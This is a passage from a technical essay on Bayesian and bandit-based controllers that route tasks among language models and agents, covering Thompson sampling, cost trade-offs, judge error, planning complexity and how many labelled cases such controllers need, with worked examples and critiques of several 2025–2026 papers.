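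Suppose a success is worth 100 units, a cheap model costs 2 and a strong model costs 20. The strong model is better only if its success rate is more than 18 percentage points higher. The draws below are invented.

| Task | Cheap model: belief and draw | Strong model: belief and draw | Value after cost | Choice and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1), 0.62 | Beta(1, 1), 0.71 | 60 or 51 | Cheap, success |
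| 2 | Beta(2, 1), 0.55 | Beta(1, 1), 0.90 | 53 or 70 | Strong, success |
| 3 | Beta(2, 1), 0.81 | Beta(2, 1), 0.74 | 79 or 54 | Cheap, failure |
| 4 | Beta(2, 2), 0.38 | Beta(2, 1), 0.83 | 36 or 63 | Strong, success |

After four tasks, the beliefs are Beta(2, 2) for the cheap model and Beta(3, 1) for the strong one. Their average success rates are 0.5 and 0.75, so the expected values after cost are 48 and 55. The controller would still send the next task to the cheap model about 40 per cent of the time, because that is the probability, given the results so far, that the cheap model is the better value. Suppose that after more tasks the cheap model has solved 70 of 100 and the strong one 80 of 100. The controller then chooses the strong model only about 9 per cent of the time, even though it is almost certainly more accurate, because a 10-point gap in success rate doesn't justify its higher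 price.

Thompson sampling is not generally Bayes-optimal, even in the classical settings where Papamarkou and colleagues describe it that way. If the fifth task were the last, further learning would have no value, and the best choice would be the strong model. Thompson sampling would still pick the cheap model 40 per cent of the time and lose 2.8 units on average. It uses a Bayesian belief to make a choice that isn't Bayes-consistent in the sense of the first section. In the 1970s, John Gittins found an exactly optimal rule for the case where the models' rates are independent and later rewards count for steadily less. Thompson sampling is popular because it is much easier to compute and adapt, and its average shortfall per task shrinks towards zero over a long run.

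Some controllers divide by cost instead of subtracting it. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) choose the agent with the highest ratio of estimated correctness to cost. Under this rule, the strong model in the example would have to be ten times as likely to succeed as the cheap one to be chosen, however much a success is worth. If a success were worth 1,000 units, subtracting the cost would favour the strong model if it were more than 1.8 percentage points more accurate. Dividing makes sense when the budget is fixed and can't pay for every task, but if every task needs an answer, it can send nearly all of them to a weak model.

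The example also treats all tasks alike. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that estimates from Beta counts pooled over all queries converge to each model's average accuracy. Suppose half the tasks are formatting, where the cheap model succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the strong one 95 per cent, and half are debugging, where the rates are 40 and 80 per cent. The strong model is 22.5 percentage points better on average, so a controller with pooled counts ends up sending it every task and earns 67.5 units per task. If the controller keeps separate counts for each kind of task, it learns to send formatting to the cheap model and debugging to the strong one, and earns 74 units per task.

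### Missing, late and outdated results

The controller sees only the result of the model it chose. Running every model on every request would reveal the other results, but with ten similarly priced models it would cost about ten times as much. Suppose the strong model fails its first task, which lowers its estimated success rate to a third and its expected value after cost to 13. A controller that always picks the highest expected value won't use it again unless the cheap model's estimated rate falls to about 15 per cent, even if the strong model is actually right 95 per cent of the time. Thompson sampling avoids this because it occasionally draws a high rate for the strong model and so tries it again.

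Providers also change models and prices without notice. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) handles this by discounting old results. Each new request multiplies the weight of every earlier result by a factor γ. With γ = 0.997, a result from 333 requests ago has 37 per cent of its original weight, and one from 1,000 requests ago has 5 per cent.

Suppose a model has solved 70 per cent of 10,000 tasks when an update lowers its true success rate to 40 per cent. After 300 more tasks, the undiscounted estimate is still 69 per cent, while the discounted one has fallen to 52 per cent. But discounting also limits the controller to at most about 333 tasks' worth of evidence, so it can't reliably detect a difference of two or three percentage points between models.

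Discounting also makes the system more likely to retry models it hasn't used recently. If the strong model goes unused for 1,000 requests, its record of 80 successes and 20 failures shrinks to about 4 and 1. The belief about its success rate becomes much wider, so high draws become more common. Taberner-Miller's router uses upper confidence bounds, a non-Bayesian alternative to random draws, and also tends to return to unused models. The router limits how far uncertainty can grow because it would otherwise eventually choose a long-unused expensive model whatever the budget.

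Taberner-Miller tested the router on 1,824 prompts with three models whose prices differed by a factor of up to 530. The router kept average spending within 0.4 per cent of the target. A language model scored quality from 0 to 1, and adapting to changes in price and quality raised the router's score by up to 0.071.

A model's measured success can drop because the model has become worse or because the router has started sending it harder tasks. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) points out that telling these causes apart requires comparable data on several models, though not for every request.

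Success labels often arrive late. A user may reject an answer hours after receiving it, and by then the router has handled many more tasks. In the meantime, a rule that always chooses the highest score would send all similar tasks to the same model, while Thompson sampling spreads them across models because it makes a new random draw for each task. Taberner-Miller's router stores each request's features so that it can learn from late results.

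When nobody supplies labels, another language model often judges the answers. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Agentic AI*, analyse what this does to Thompson sampling. If the judge accepts a fraction ε₁ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ε₂ of right ones, a model with true success rate θ appears to succeed at the rate

δθ + ε₁, where δ = 1 − ε₁ − ε₂

As long as δ is positive, the best model still looks best. But the differences between models are multiplied by δ, which makes them smaller, so the controller takes longer to detect them and the bound on its total shortfall grows by a factor of 1/δ.

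That result leaves out prices. Suppose the judge accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, so δ is 0.7. A true gap of 20 points between the strong and cheap models then looks like 14. If the strong model is worth its extra price at 20 points but not at 14, the controller settles on the wrong model however much data it collects. An engineer who knows the judge's error rates can correct this by subtracting ε₁ from each model's apparent rate and dividing by δ.

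Hosseini and colleagues also assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent. If it is more lenient towards one of them, it can rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of right answers from both agents, but 40 per cent of the first agent's wrong answers and only 10 per cent of the second's. True success rates of 60 and 70 per cent would then appear as 70 and 66 per cent.

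A new model has no record, so the engineer can use an informative prior instead and express its strength as a number of imaginary tasks. Suppose published benchmarks suggest a success rate of 80 per cent. Beta(8, 2) gives this claim the weight of 10 tasks, and Beta(80, 20) gives it the weight of 100. If the model then solves only 10 of its first 20 real tasks, the estimates fall to 60 and 75 per cent respectively. A weak prior is therefore safer when the benchmarks differ from the controller's own tasks. Taberner-Miller's router combines priors from past data with a short period of compulsory trials, and it integrated a new model within about 142 requests.

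*Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) addresses the lack of data differently, by running a lightweight language model and a full agent on the same small set of questions and storing their answers and response times. For each new question, a language model chooses between the two based on the most similar stored cases. These cases contain no correctness labels, so the method still depends on how well that model recognises good answers.

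The controller can also share evidence across models. With ten models and 20 kinds of task, it would otherwise have to estimate 200 separate success rates, most of them from little data. If it describes each model by features such as its family, size and benchmark scores, it can use results from one model to update its beliefs about similar ones. *RouteProfile* (2026) builds such descriptions of new models from public technical reports and model cards. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) uses correlations between models to share evidence.

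### Four routing systems

REDEREF, Hosseini and colleagues' controller, is the closest of the four to textbook Thompson sampling. It starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior on the success rate of each of 16 agents. Six are specialists with their own document collections, and ten are generalists. The controller draws a rate for each agent and calls the agent with the highest. A judge then declares success or failure. After a failure, the controller rewrites the query and draws again, leaving out agents it has just used. Price limits the total number of calls but doesn't affect which agent the controller chooses.

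Hosseini and colleagues built each test task from questions for four to six different agents, so that no agent could complete it alone. An agent's rate therefore represents the chance that calling it will improve the current set of answers. They compared REDEREF with the same system choosing agents at random. Both succeeded on about 96.5 per cent of tasks, but REDEREF used 28 per cent fewer tokens and 17 per cent fewer agent calls. (Another count in the paper shows a smaller saving, from 11.5 attempted agents to 10.7.)

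Other results suggest that its beliefs had only a weak effect on its choices. Over 55 electrical-engineering tasks, its belief in the relevant specialist rose from 0.50 to 0.84, but the average number of rounds before it called that specialist fell only from 8.1 to 6.9. Calling the 16 agents in random order would take 8.5 rounds on average. When the researchers made the biology agent give bad answers, that agent's average belief score fell from 0.35 to 0.23 and it stopped contributing to final answers. The experiments don't test the obvious alternative of matching each question to the agents' stated subjects, which might do better than either method.

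*KABB* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) chooses a group of models for each task and has another model merge their answers. It creates 24 "experts" by giving six open models different prompts, and keeps a Beta distribution for each group's success rate, with older results counting for less. A group's score is its average success rate multiplied by measures of how well its skills fit the task and each other.

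KABB is only partly Bayesian. Each update adds the result to the counts, but also adds a fraction of a success based on how well the experts' skills match the task. That match isn't new evidence. If it has the same weight as a result, a group that succeeds half the time but has a match score of 0.9 will end up with an estimated success rate of 0.7. Zhang and colleagues call their method Thompson sampling, but the formula in the paper uses the mean of the Beta distribution instead of a random draw, so it doesn't explore the way Thompson sampling does.

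On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-4 model, KABB won 77.9 per cent of comparisons. Mixture-of-Agents, which calls all six models and merges their answers, won 68.1 per cent, and KABB could match that at about a seventh of the cost. But DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models, won 80.1 per cent alone. Without the two DeepSeek models, KABB won 62.4 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for the best remaining model and between 54.8 and 60.2 per cent for versions of it that chose experts by tree search or reinforcement learning.

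*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, listed by ICML for 2026) presents BOT-Orch, a controller that isn't Bayesian. It keeps a running average of each agent's reward and subtracts a penalty for mismatch, the distance between the outcomes the agent tends to produce and those the task calls for. It then chooses an agent at random, favouring those with higher scores. The tests involved no language models. In the first simulation, every agent had the same average reward, and BOT-Orch's total shortfall was 123, compared with 258 for UCB1, a standard confidence-bound rule, and 261 for random choice. The comparison is little evidence of how well BOT-Orch learns, because the shortfall includes the mismatch penalty, which UCB1 ignores, and about 94 per cent of BOT-Orch's advantage over UCB1 came from lower mismatch.

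A second test used real breast tumour records, with a classifier and a simulated human doctor as the two agents. BOT-Orch diagnosed 98.0 per cent of patients correctly, against 90.2 per cent for UCB1 and 91.7 per cent for random choice. Accuracy is a fairer measure here, but BOT-Orch's penalty can vary from patient to patient, while UCB1 learns only which agent is better overall. A comparison with a method that also used patient features would show whether the penalty itself helps.

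The fourth system also uses confidence bounds instead of a posterior. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a router that predicts from the text of a prompt how likely each of six models is to satisfy the user. If the answer fails, the router adds it to the prompt and chooses again, up to four times. One version ignores cost, another divides predicted reward by cost, and a third plans the whole budget to use strong models early. The table gives averages over four benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics. The earlier routers MetaLLM and MixLLM had to retry the same model after a failure.

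| Method | Correct at first attempt | Correct within four attempts | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, best single model | 50.9% | – | $0.23 |
| MetaLLM | – | 57.3% | $0.45 |
| MixLLM | – | 64.3% | $2.27 |
| Router ignoring cost | 47.9% | 72.0% | $1.51 |
| Router dividing by cost | 52.4% | 69.2% | $0.26 |
| Router planning the budget | 71.1% | 74.8% | $0.33 |

On the first attempt, the router that ignores cost did slightly worse than always using Gemini. Its advantage came from switching to another model after feedback that an answer was wrong. In three of the benchmarks, a DeepSeek-R1 grader provided that feedback, and a deployed system may not have feedback that is as fast or reliable.

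The budget-planning router reportedly solved 60.4 per cent of AIME problems at the first attempt, although the best single model solved only 20 per cent and the scores of all six models add up to 60 per cent. Even a perfect router could hardly do this, so the single-model and first-attempt scores probably aren't comparable.

### When choosing between agents helps

Bhatt and colleagues derive a condition for routing to be worthwhile. They divide tasks into regions, such as school subjects, and have the controller pick one agent for each task. They then take the ratio of the accuracy from always picking the best agent for the region to the accuracy from picking at random. If all agents are equally accurate within each region, the ratio is 1, and routing can help only by saving money, which requires agents that differ in cost.

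This follows almost directly from the definition. The theorem also shows that the ratio can be arbitrarily large for some choices of agents, but it doesn't give the gain for any particular set.

Comparing routing with random choice also makes it look useful when it isn't. Suppose one agent answers 90 per cent of mathematics questions and 80 per cent of law questions correctly, and another answers 60 and 50 per cent. With equal numbers of each question, perfect routing scores 85 per cent and random choice scores 70, a ratio of 1.21, but always using the first agent also scores 85. If each agent instead scores 90 per cent in its own subject and 50 per cent in the other, perfect routing scores 90 and either agent alone scores 70. So routing beats the best single agent only if different agents are best for different tasks, after allowing for cost. Learning which agent is best overall can still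 be worthwhile, but after that the controller can send every task to that agent until something changes.

The condition also applies only to choosing one agent per task. Using two equally accurate agents together can still help if they make different mistakes, because one can check the other's answer or try the task after the other fails. Agents that seem equally good across a region may also differ on narrower kinds of task within it.

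Bhatt and colleagues' selection rule can miss the gains that their condition identifies. It multiplies an agent's accuracy in the current region by its average accuracy over all regions. Suppose one agent scores 90 per cent in mathematics and 30 in law, and another scores 80 in both. For a mathematics question the products are 0.54 and 0.64, so the rule picks the agent that is less accurate in mathematics. Accuracy in law shouldn't affect this choice, because using an agent now doesn't commit the controller to using it later.

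Bhatt and colleagues also tested the approach with 80 people answering multiple-choice mathematics questions, who could hand a question to a language model or to a simulated human of average ability. In a pilot without any help, people scored about 60 per cent. With the option to hand questions over, they scored 58 per cent, and with suggestions about when to do so, 61 per cent. Forcing people to hand over the next question of the same type after a mistake raised the score to 65 per cent. With so few participants, the smaller differences may be due to chance. Better routing may not explain the 65 per cent, since giving each type of question to the average person or the model, whichever was better at it, would score only about 62 per cent. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the rule made people more alert.

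Whether the suggestions were good advice depends on the utility. Participants gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for handing a question to the model. On college mathematics, the model was right 51 per cent of the time and the average person 44 per cent, so handing over improved accuracy. But handing over earned an average of 2.1 points per question, compared with 4.4 for answering alone.

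## What the posterior and the plan cost to compute

The examples so far have counted the cost of the controller's calls but not of its own calculations. The controller also has to obtain likelihoods, update its belief, and plan ahead, and someone has to build its probability model and keep it current. Updating a belief over a few states takes microseconds, but it can take thousands of tasks to recover the cost of the labelled cases used to build the model.

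### Updating the belief

With *K* hidden states, Bayes' rule takes *K* multiplications and a rescaling. If a call may also change the state, the controller sums over *K*² possible changes. With 1,000 states, that is about a million multiplications, which an ordinary processor finishes in roughly a millisecond. A language-model call usually takes a second or more.

Updating takes a lot of computation when the hidden state has many parts. If a phone can have any combination of 19 faults, there are 524,288 possible states, and with 40 faults there are about a trillion. A Bayesian network avoids listing them all by recording only which unknowns depend directly on which others. If the faults occur independently, 19 probabilities are enough at first. Once the customer reports that the phone still doesn't work, the faults are no longer independent, because ruling one out makes the others more likely.

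Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. Both results concern the worst case as networks grow, so they don't prevent inference in a controller that only has to track whether a program is correct, or which of four grades an applicant belongs to.

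### Obtaining the likelihoods

Amin's hiring controller spends nearly all its time obtaining likelihoods. Five models each rate a résumé against four states, so every observation needs 20 calls. At about a second each, the calls take 20 seconds in sequence, or 1 to 2 seconds in parallel. Amin estimates the price at $0.042 per résumé. About 27 per cent of applicants then have a phone interview, which needs another 20 calls and raises the average to $0.053 per applicant.

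This cost is trivial for hiring, since one phone interview costs $150, as much as scoring about 3,600 résumés. But in the coding example, one of the critics is a single call to a small language model, and making 20 calls to interpret its reply would cost far more than the reply. Amin also notes that a delay of a few seconds rules the method out for systems that must respond within a tenth of a second.

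The number of calls grows with both the number of models and the number of states, so with five models, ten states would need 50 calls. Asking each model to rate all the states in one reply would cut Amin's 20 calls to five and let the model compare the states. A table of counts or a fitted predictor needs no further model calls once the message has arrived, however many states there are.

### How fast the plan grows

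To plan ahead, the controller has to consider each call it could make, each result that call could return, and each call it could make next. The survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the cost of looking *D* steps ahead as proportional to

(|*A*| × |*Z*|)^*D* × |*S*|²

where |*A*| is the number of actions, |*Z*| the number of possible observations and |*S*| the number of states. The table shows how many beliefs the controller reaches at the deepest level. The last column assumes that it can process a million beliefs per second.

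| Calls planned ahead | 5 possible calls, 2 results each | 5 possible calls, 10 results each | Time for the 10-result case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 0.05 milliseconds |
| 2 | 100 | 2,500 | 2.5 milliseconds |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 312.5 million | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 10 billion | 98 million billion | 3,100 years |

Free text makes this worse because a call can return far more than ten different paragraphs. Even if each call could return only the 65,536 answer patterns of the earlier financial-news example, two calls would have over four billion possible pairs of results.

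Small problems can be much easier to compute than the formula suggests. Suppose the controller has five independent pass-or-fail critics, it can use each one only once, and the program doesn't change while they are being used. The order of the results then doesn't affect the controller's belief. Each critic has either not been used, returned a pass or returned a fail, so there are only 3⁵ = 243 situations to evaluate. With ten critics there are 59,049, which is still manageable. The saving shrinks if the controller can also ask for revisions, because a pass before a revision means something different from a pass after it.

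Planning with a hidden state is hard in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists. If the controller can see the state, dynamic programming solves the same problem in polynomial time. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best policy among those with short descriptions is NP^PP-complete, which is a lower complexity class but probably still impractical for large problems.

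Planning is even harder without a central controller. If several agents each act only on their own observations, finding their best joint plan provably takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied the narrower problem of choosing which observations to buy, and found that the answer depends on how the unknowns are connected:

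- In a chain, where each unknown depends directly only on its neighbours, their algorithm finds the best observations efficiently. An example is choosing when to read one temperature sensor.
- In a polytree, a network with at most one path between any two unknowns, choosing the best *k* observations is NP^PP-complete, even though updating beliefs in such a network is easy.
- In a naive Bayes model, which has one hidden state and observations that are independent given that state, even calculating the exact value of a given set of observations is #P-complete. This class of counting problems is at least as hard as NP.

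The naive Bayes result is the most relevant here, because a controller with independent critics uses that model. The value of one more critic is still easy to calculate. Valuing many critics at once is hard, because twenty different pass-or-fail critics can return about a million patterns of results, and the exact value is an average over all of them.

An approximate value takes much less computation to find. In the earlier example where verification cost 40, the controller could simulate 10,000 patterns of results and average what it would earn after each. These earnings are between 0 and 60 before subtracting the cost of the critics, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.3 units.

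### What the approximations give up

Looking only one call ahead takes the least computation of any general method. With five pass-or-fail checks, the controller compares only ten possible beliefs. But it misses plans whose first call is useful only when combined with a later one, such as inspecting two modules to see whether they match. Krause and Guestrin point out that choosing observations greedily has no performance guarantee in general.

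Amin simplifies even the one-step calculation. The controller assumes that a phone interview reveals everything with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so the interview is worth 0.7 times as much as perfect information. For the earlier résumé, the four states have probabilities of 39, 38, 19 and 4 per cent. With Amin's costs, rejecting this applicant would cost $7,300 on average and a full interview $1,925. Perfect information would reduce the lower of these costs by $975, to $950. A phone interview is therefore worth 0.7 × $975, or about $680, well above its price of $150.

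(As printed, Amin's formula also includes the phone interview among the actions available without further information. That would limit its value to $105, so the controller would never hold one. Amin reports 273 phone interviews for 1,000 applicants, so the experiment presumably left it out.)

The shortcut is only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.63 between predicted and actual savings. In one of Amin's examples, a clear case, the formula predicted that the interview would save $200, but it saved $80. In another, an ambiguous case, the formula predicted $120, but the interview saved $220. If the interview cost $150, both errors would lead to the wrong choice.

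A controller can also search *D* steps ahead and use a rough estimate for everything beyond. If that estimate is never wrong by more than ε, *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* gives an error bound of γ^*D* × ε, where γ is the discount factor applied to rewards at each step. With γ at 0.95, searching three steps ahead reduces the bound by only 14 per cent. If later rewards count in full, searching deeper doesn't improve the bound, although the plan becomes exact once the search covers every remaining call.

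Pruning can save work without losing accuracy. The controller calculates upper and lower limits on each branch's value and skips any branch whose upper limit is below another branch's lower limit. The value of perfect information provides a simple upper limit on what further checks could be worth. In the example with independent critics, two passes raise the belief to 95.8 per cent. Perfect information is then worth 0.042 × 40, or about 1.7 units. Every check costs at least 2 units, so no sequence of checks can be worthwhile, and the controller can stop without searching.

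Larger systems usually rely on sampling. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes planners that store a belief as a collection of particles, each one a possible state. A simulator moves the particles forward under different actions, and the planner averages the results. This works even when there are too many states to list, but the particles can miss rare states. With 1,000 particles, there is a 37 per cent chance that none represents a state with a probability of one in a thousand. If that state is the true one, later evidence can't add it to the belief unless the planner adds new particles.

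The planner in *DESPOT* (2016) also limits the size of the tree by exploring only the observations that occur in a sample of simulated futures. With five actions, ten observations and five steps, 500 futures produce at most 5⁵ × 500, or about 1.6 million, beliefs at the deepest level, compared with 312.5 million in the full tree. An elaborate plan can fit chance features of those 500 futures, so the method favours smaller plans. Its performance guarantee is strongest when a small plan performs nearly as well as the best possible one.

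Variational methods replace the true belief with the closest one of a simpler kind, often one in which all the unknowns are independent. This makes updating fast but can lose information the controller needs. Suppose exactly one of two faults is present, and each is equally likely. No belief that treats the faults as independent can represent this. The usual variational method would give one fault a probability of 1, so the controller would have no reason to check the other.

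An engineer can also do the planning before deployment, by training a small neural network on simulated or recorded tasks to choose the next call. Each decision then takes only one quick pass through the network. But the network may choose poorly on histories unlike those in training, and the engineer may have to retrain it if prices change.

### Solving the decisions in advance

If the controller keeps meeting the same situations, it can instead look up decisions that an engineer has already solved. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, call a model run this way a Bellman language model. Simple rules reduce each conversation to a state made up of a few facts, such as what the problem is and which checks remain. The engineer estimates the probabilities and costs from past conversations, then solves for the best move in each state. If the current state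 has a stored move, the controller makes it without calling the language model; otherwise, it calls the model as usual.

The main test was a benchmark in which simulated customers need help with faulty phones. In 1,721 training conversations, agents sent 18,254 different messages but reached only 69 distinct decision states. The last 179 conversations added no new states, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1.7 per cent of similar conversations would add one. On the test sets, 2 of 965 conversations reached a new state.

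In an earlier version of the phone-support controller, one step took about 66 microseconds. At that speed, the controller could take around 15,000 steps during a one-second model call. The table shows results for the final version on 114 test tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 33 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with the controller | 109 | 1.5 |
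| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 110 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the controller | 112 | 0.25 |

Putting the solution in Qwen's prompt was less effective than running it as a controller. On an earlier set of 114 tasks, adding a checklist to the prompt raised the number solved from 31 to 69, but the model still made about 23 calls per conversation. Running the same solution as a controller solved 102 tasks with about five calls per conversation. Vatsa and Eiers also fine-tuned Qwen on Opus's successful conversations. The tuned model solved 100 of the tasks in the table but made 17.6 calls per conversation.

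These results support executing stored decisions more than they support Bayesian planning. The main phone-support controller follows a fixed order of checks and doesn't use a belief. The order hardly mattered. On the earlier set of tasks, the controller solved 102 with the calculated order, 103 with the order in the benchmark's guide, and 97 with a random order. Most of the gain came from making every relevant check before handing the customer to a human.

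Beliefs mattered more in another of their tests, on failed software-test jobs at Mozilla. Each failure was either a real fault or a passing glitch. The controller could rerun the job, pay a language model to read the error lines, dismiss the failure, undo the code change or call a person. The average cost per failure depended on how the controller used its belief:

- $32.79 if it acted as though the most probable explanation were certain;
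- $16.49 if it used the whole belief but assumed that all uncertainty would disappear after the next step, so that it never paid for information;
- $14.16 if it planned over future beliefs.

A fixed rule of rerunning the job once and then calling a person cost $13.23, which was not significantly different from the full planner's cost.

The method can save model calls only on recurring decisions. When a coding agent worked on problems in SymPy, a mathematics library, the state determined what to do on only 15 to 22 per cent of its turns, because most of the work was writing code. The controller succeeded on 19 of 63 attempts, the same number as a rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test.

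An AI coding agent wrote each controller under the researchers' direction, in 300 to 1,250 lines of code. The phone-support controller went through three versions. With Opus, it saved about $0.48 per conversation, so if it cost $1,000 to build, it would pay for itself after about 2,100 conversations.

### A cheap gate for work done early

Some controllers need so little planning that a short formula is enough. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) considers a workflow in which each step normally waits for the one before it. The controller can guess the earlier step's output and start the next step at once, which saves time if the guess is good but wastes the price of a call if it is bad. The controller may do this only for steps it can safely redo, which excludes sending an email.

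The hidden quantity is *P*, the chance that the guess will be good enough. The controller tracks it with a Beta distribution, like some of the routers in the previous section. It starts the next step early if

*P* × *L* − (1 − *P*) × *C* ≥ (1 − α) × *C*

where *L* is the value of the time saved, *C* is the price of the call, and α is a setting between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the operator prefers speed to saving money. In one of Fareed's examples, a prior of Beta(1.4, 0.6) followed by three successes and one failure gives *P* = 4.4/6, or 0.733. The time saved is worth $0.05 and the call costs $0.0165, so the left side is about $0.032. With α at 0.5, the right side is about $0.008, and the controller goes ahead.

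Unless α is 1, the controller rejects some gambles that would pay off on average. At *P* = 0.4, the gamble is worth about $0.010, but the controller requires at least $0.0165 when α is 0. This requirement is equivalent to adding a charge to every early start, so the rule can still be Bayes-consistent for an operator whose utility includes that charge.

Computing the formula takes only a few multiplications, but guessing the earlier output and checking whether the guess was close enough may both require models. Fareed leaves this overhead out of the formula and acknowledges that it could cancel the time saved. The tests don't show whether it does, because they simulate successes and failures without running a language model.

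### How many labelled cases the model needs

Fareed's gate learns a single rate for each link between steps. In a simulation with a true rate of 62 per cent, the 95 per cent interval still ran from 53 to 67 per cent after 200 trials. By default, each link has to complete at least 100 trial runs before going live, and the system discards the early results from those runs. When a model changes, every link that uses it goes back to trial runs for 24 hours.

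A controller with critics needs two rates per critic, one for correct programs and one for incorrect ones. To estimate a rate *p* to within *h* on either side, with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer needs approximately

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*²

| True pass rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 35 | 138 | 864 |
| 20% or 80% | 61 | 246 | 1,537 |
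| 50% | 96 | 384 | 2,401 |

Each of these numbers counts only cases in one hidden state. In the first section's example, incorrect programs pass the public tests 10 per cent of the time, so estimating that rate to within 5 points requires 138 incorrect programs. To find that many, the engineer has to label about 460 programs if 30 per cent are incorrect, or about 3,450 if 4 per cent are. Even with that many labels, the likelihood ratio of a pass could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 18.

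With three generators and five kinds of task, estimating separate rates for each pairing would require 15 × 460 = 6,900 labelled programs. Replacing one generator would mean labelling another 2,300. Adding a critic requires no new labels, because every critic can use the same labelled programs, but the engineer has to run the new critic on each one.

How precise the estimates need to be depends on the decision. Vatsa and Eiers prove that an error in a belief does no harm unless it moves the belief across a point where the best action changes. In the Mozilla test, once further evidence wasn't worth buying, the best action was to dismiss a failure if the probability of a real fault was below 12.5 per cent, undo the code change if it was above 75 per cent, and call a person in between. Mistaking 50 per cent for 30 would make no difference. But in validation data, only 72 per cent of the failures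 that the controller was most confident were real faults turned out to be real, so it was undoing changes when it should have called a person. Recalibrating its evidence lowered the average cost from $16.18 to $14.16.

In the first section's example, running the public tests is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 16 per cent of incorrect programs pass them. If the true rate is 10 per cent, an estimate accurate to within 5 points is just precise enough to show that the tests are worth running, and most of the 864 cases needed for accuracy within 2 points would be unnecessary.

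Whether the labels are worth collecting depends largely on how often the system would verify programs anyway. In that example, verifying a program without testing it first loses 20 units on average. Verifying all 460 programs to learn the rates, and testing them at 2 units each, would lose 10,120 units. The controller then gains 1.6 units per task from the tests, so it needs about 6,300 more tasks of the same kind to break even, and a new version of the generator could easily arrive before then.

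In the example where verification cost 40, by contrast, the system would verify every program even without a critic, so collecting the labels adds only the cost of running the critic. Estimating that critic's 20 per cent pass rate on incorrect programs to within 5 points takes 492 programs and costs 984 units. Using the critic gains 12.5 units per task, which recovers that cost after about 80 tasks.

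### Deciding how long to deliberate

The controller should plan further only when a better decision is worth the delay. The statistician I. J. Good made this point in 1971, when he distinguished ordinary expected-utility maximisation from a second type of rationality that also takes into account the time and effort of thinking. From the late 1980s, Eric Horvitz applied the idea to computer systems that must act under time pressure. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the chosen action, minus the loss caused by the delay. They used this to decide which lines of play a game program should examine further.

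Estimating the value of further planning also takes time, so the controller would first have to decide whether that estimate was worth making, and so on. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress with simple estimates that assume the program will act after one more computation. Like looking one call ahead, this approach can miss the value of two computations that are useful only together.

When planning is only arithmetic on stored likelihoods, doing more than necessary adds almost no expense. Excess planning becomes expensive when it requires calls to language models. Amin suggests a more accurate way to value a phone interview, in which a model writes possible interview notes and the controller works out how each set would change its belief. With 100 sets of notes, this would take 100 calls to write them and 2,000 to score them, or about $4.40 at Amin's average price. That may be reasonable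 before a $150 interview, but not before a model call that costs a few cents.

A fixed rule that takes little compute ends the regress. For example, the controller could act at once if perfect information is worth less than the cheapest check costs, and otherwise search at most three calls ahead using stored likelihoods. Fareed similarly recommends updating the guess only occasionally, such as at the end of a sentence, instead of after every word. The engineer can test several such rules on recorded tasks and choose one using a score that includes the controller's running time. The chosen rule will sometimes stop planning too early, so the controller won't always make the choice with the highest expected utility. In 1995, Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the whole program instead of each choice, by whether any other program would do better on the same machine and tasks.

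## Tests of Bayesian controllers

A Bayesian controller with correct probabilities and unlimited time to plan would do at least as well on average as any fixed rule, because it could always follow that rule. Real controllers estimate their probabilities and plan approximately, so only experiments can show whether they do better than fixed rules. The results depend heavily on the baseline. A controller that abandons hopeless tasks looks impressive compared with a rule that spends resources verifying them all, but so does any other rule that abandons them.

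The coding study, published in June 2026, compares two Bayesian controllers with eight alternatives. Theodore Papamarkou is the lead author of both this study and *Position*, so the evidence comes partly from people who had already argued for the approach. The study does report many cases in which simpler rules performed better.

### The coding experiment

Papamarkou and colleagues tested six generators on nine benchmarks, for a total of 54 pairings. The generators were GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-Coder, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and gpt-oss-20b. Five of the benchmarks require writing a function or a short program: the easy, medium and hard tiers of LiveCodeBench, plus MBPP+ and HumanEval+. SWE-Bench Lite and SWE-Bench Verified require changes to real software projects, and HumanEvalFix and CodeContests require bug fixes.

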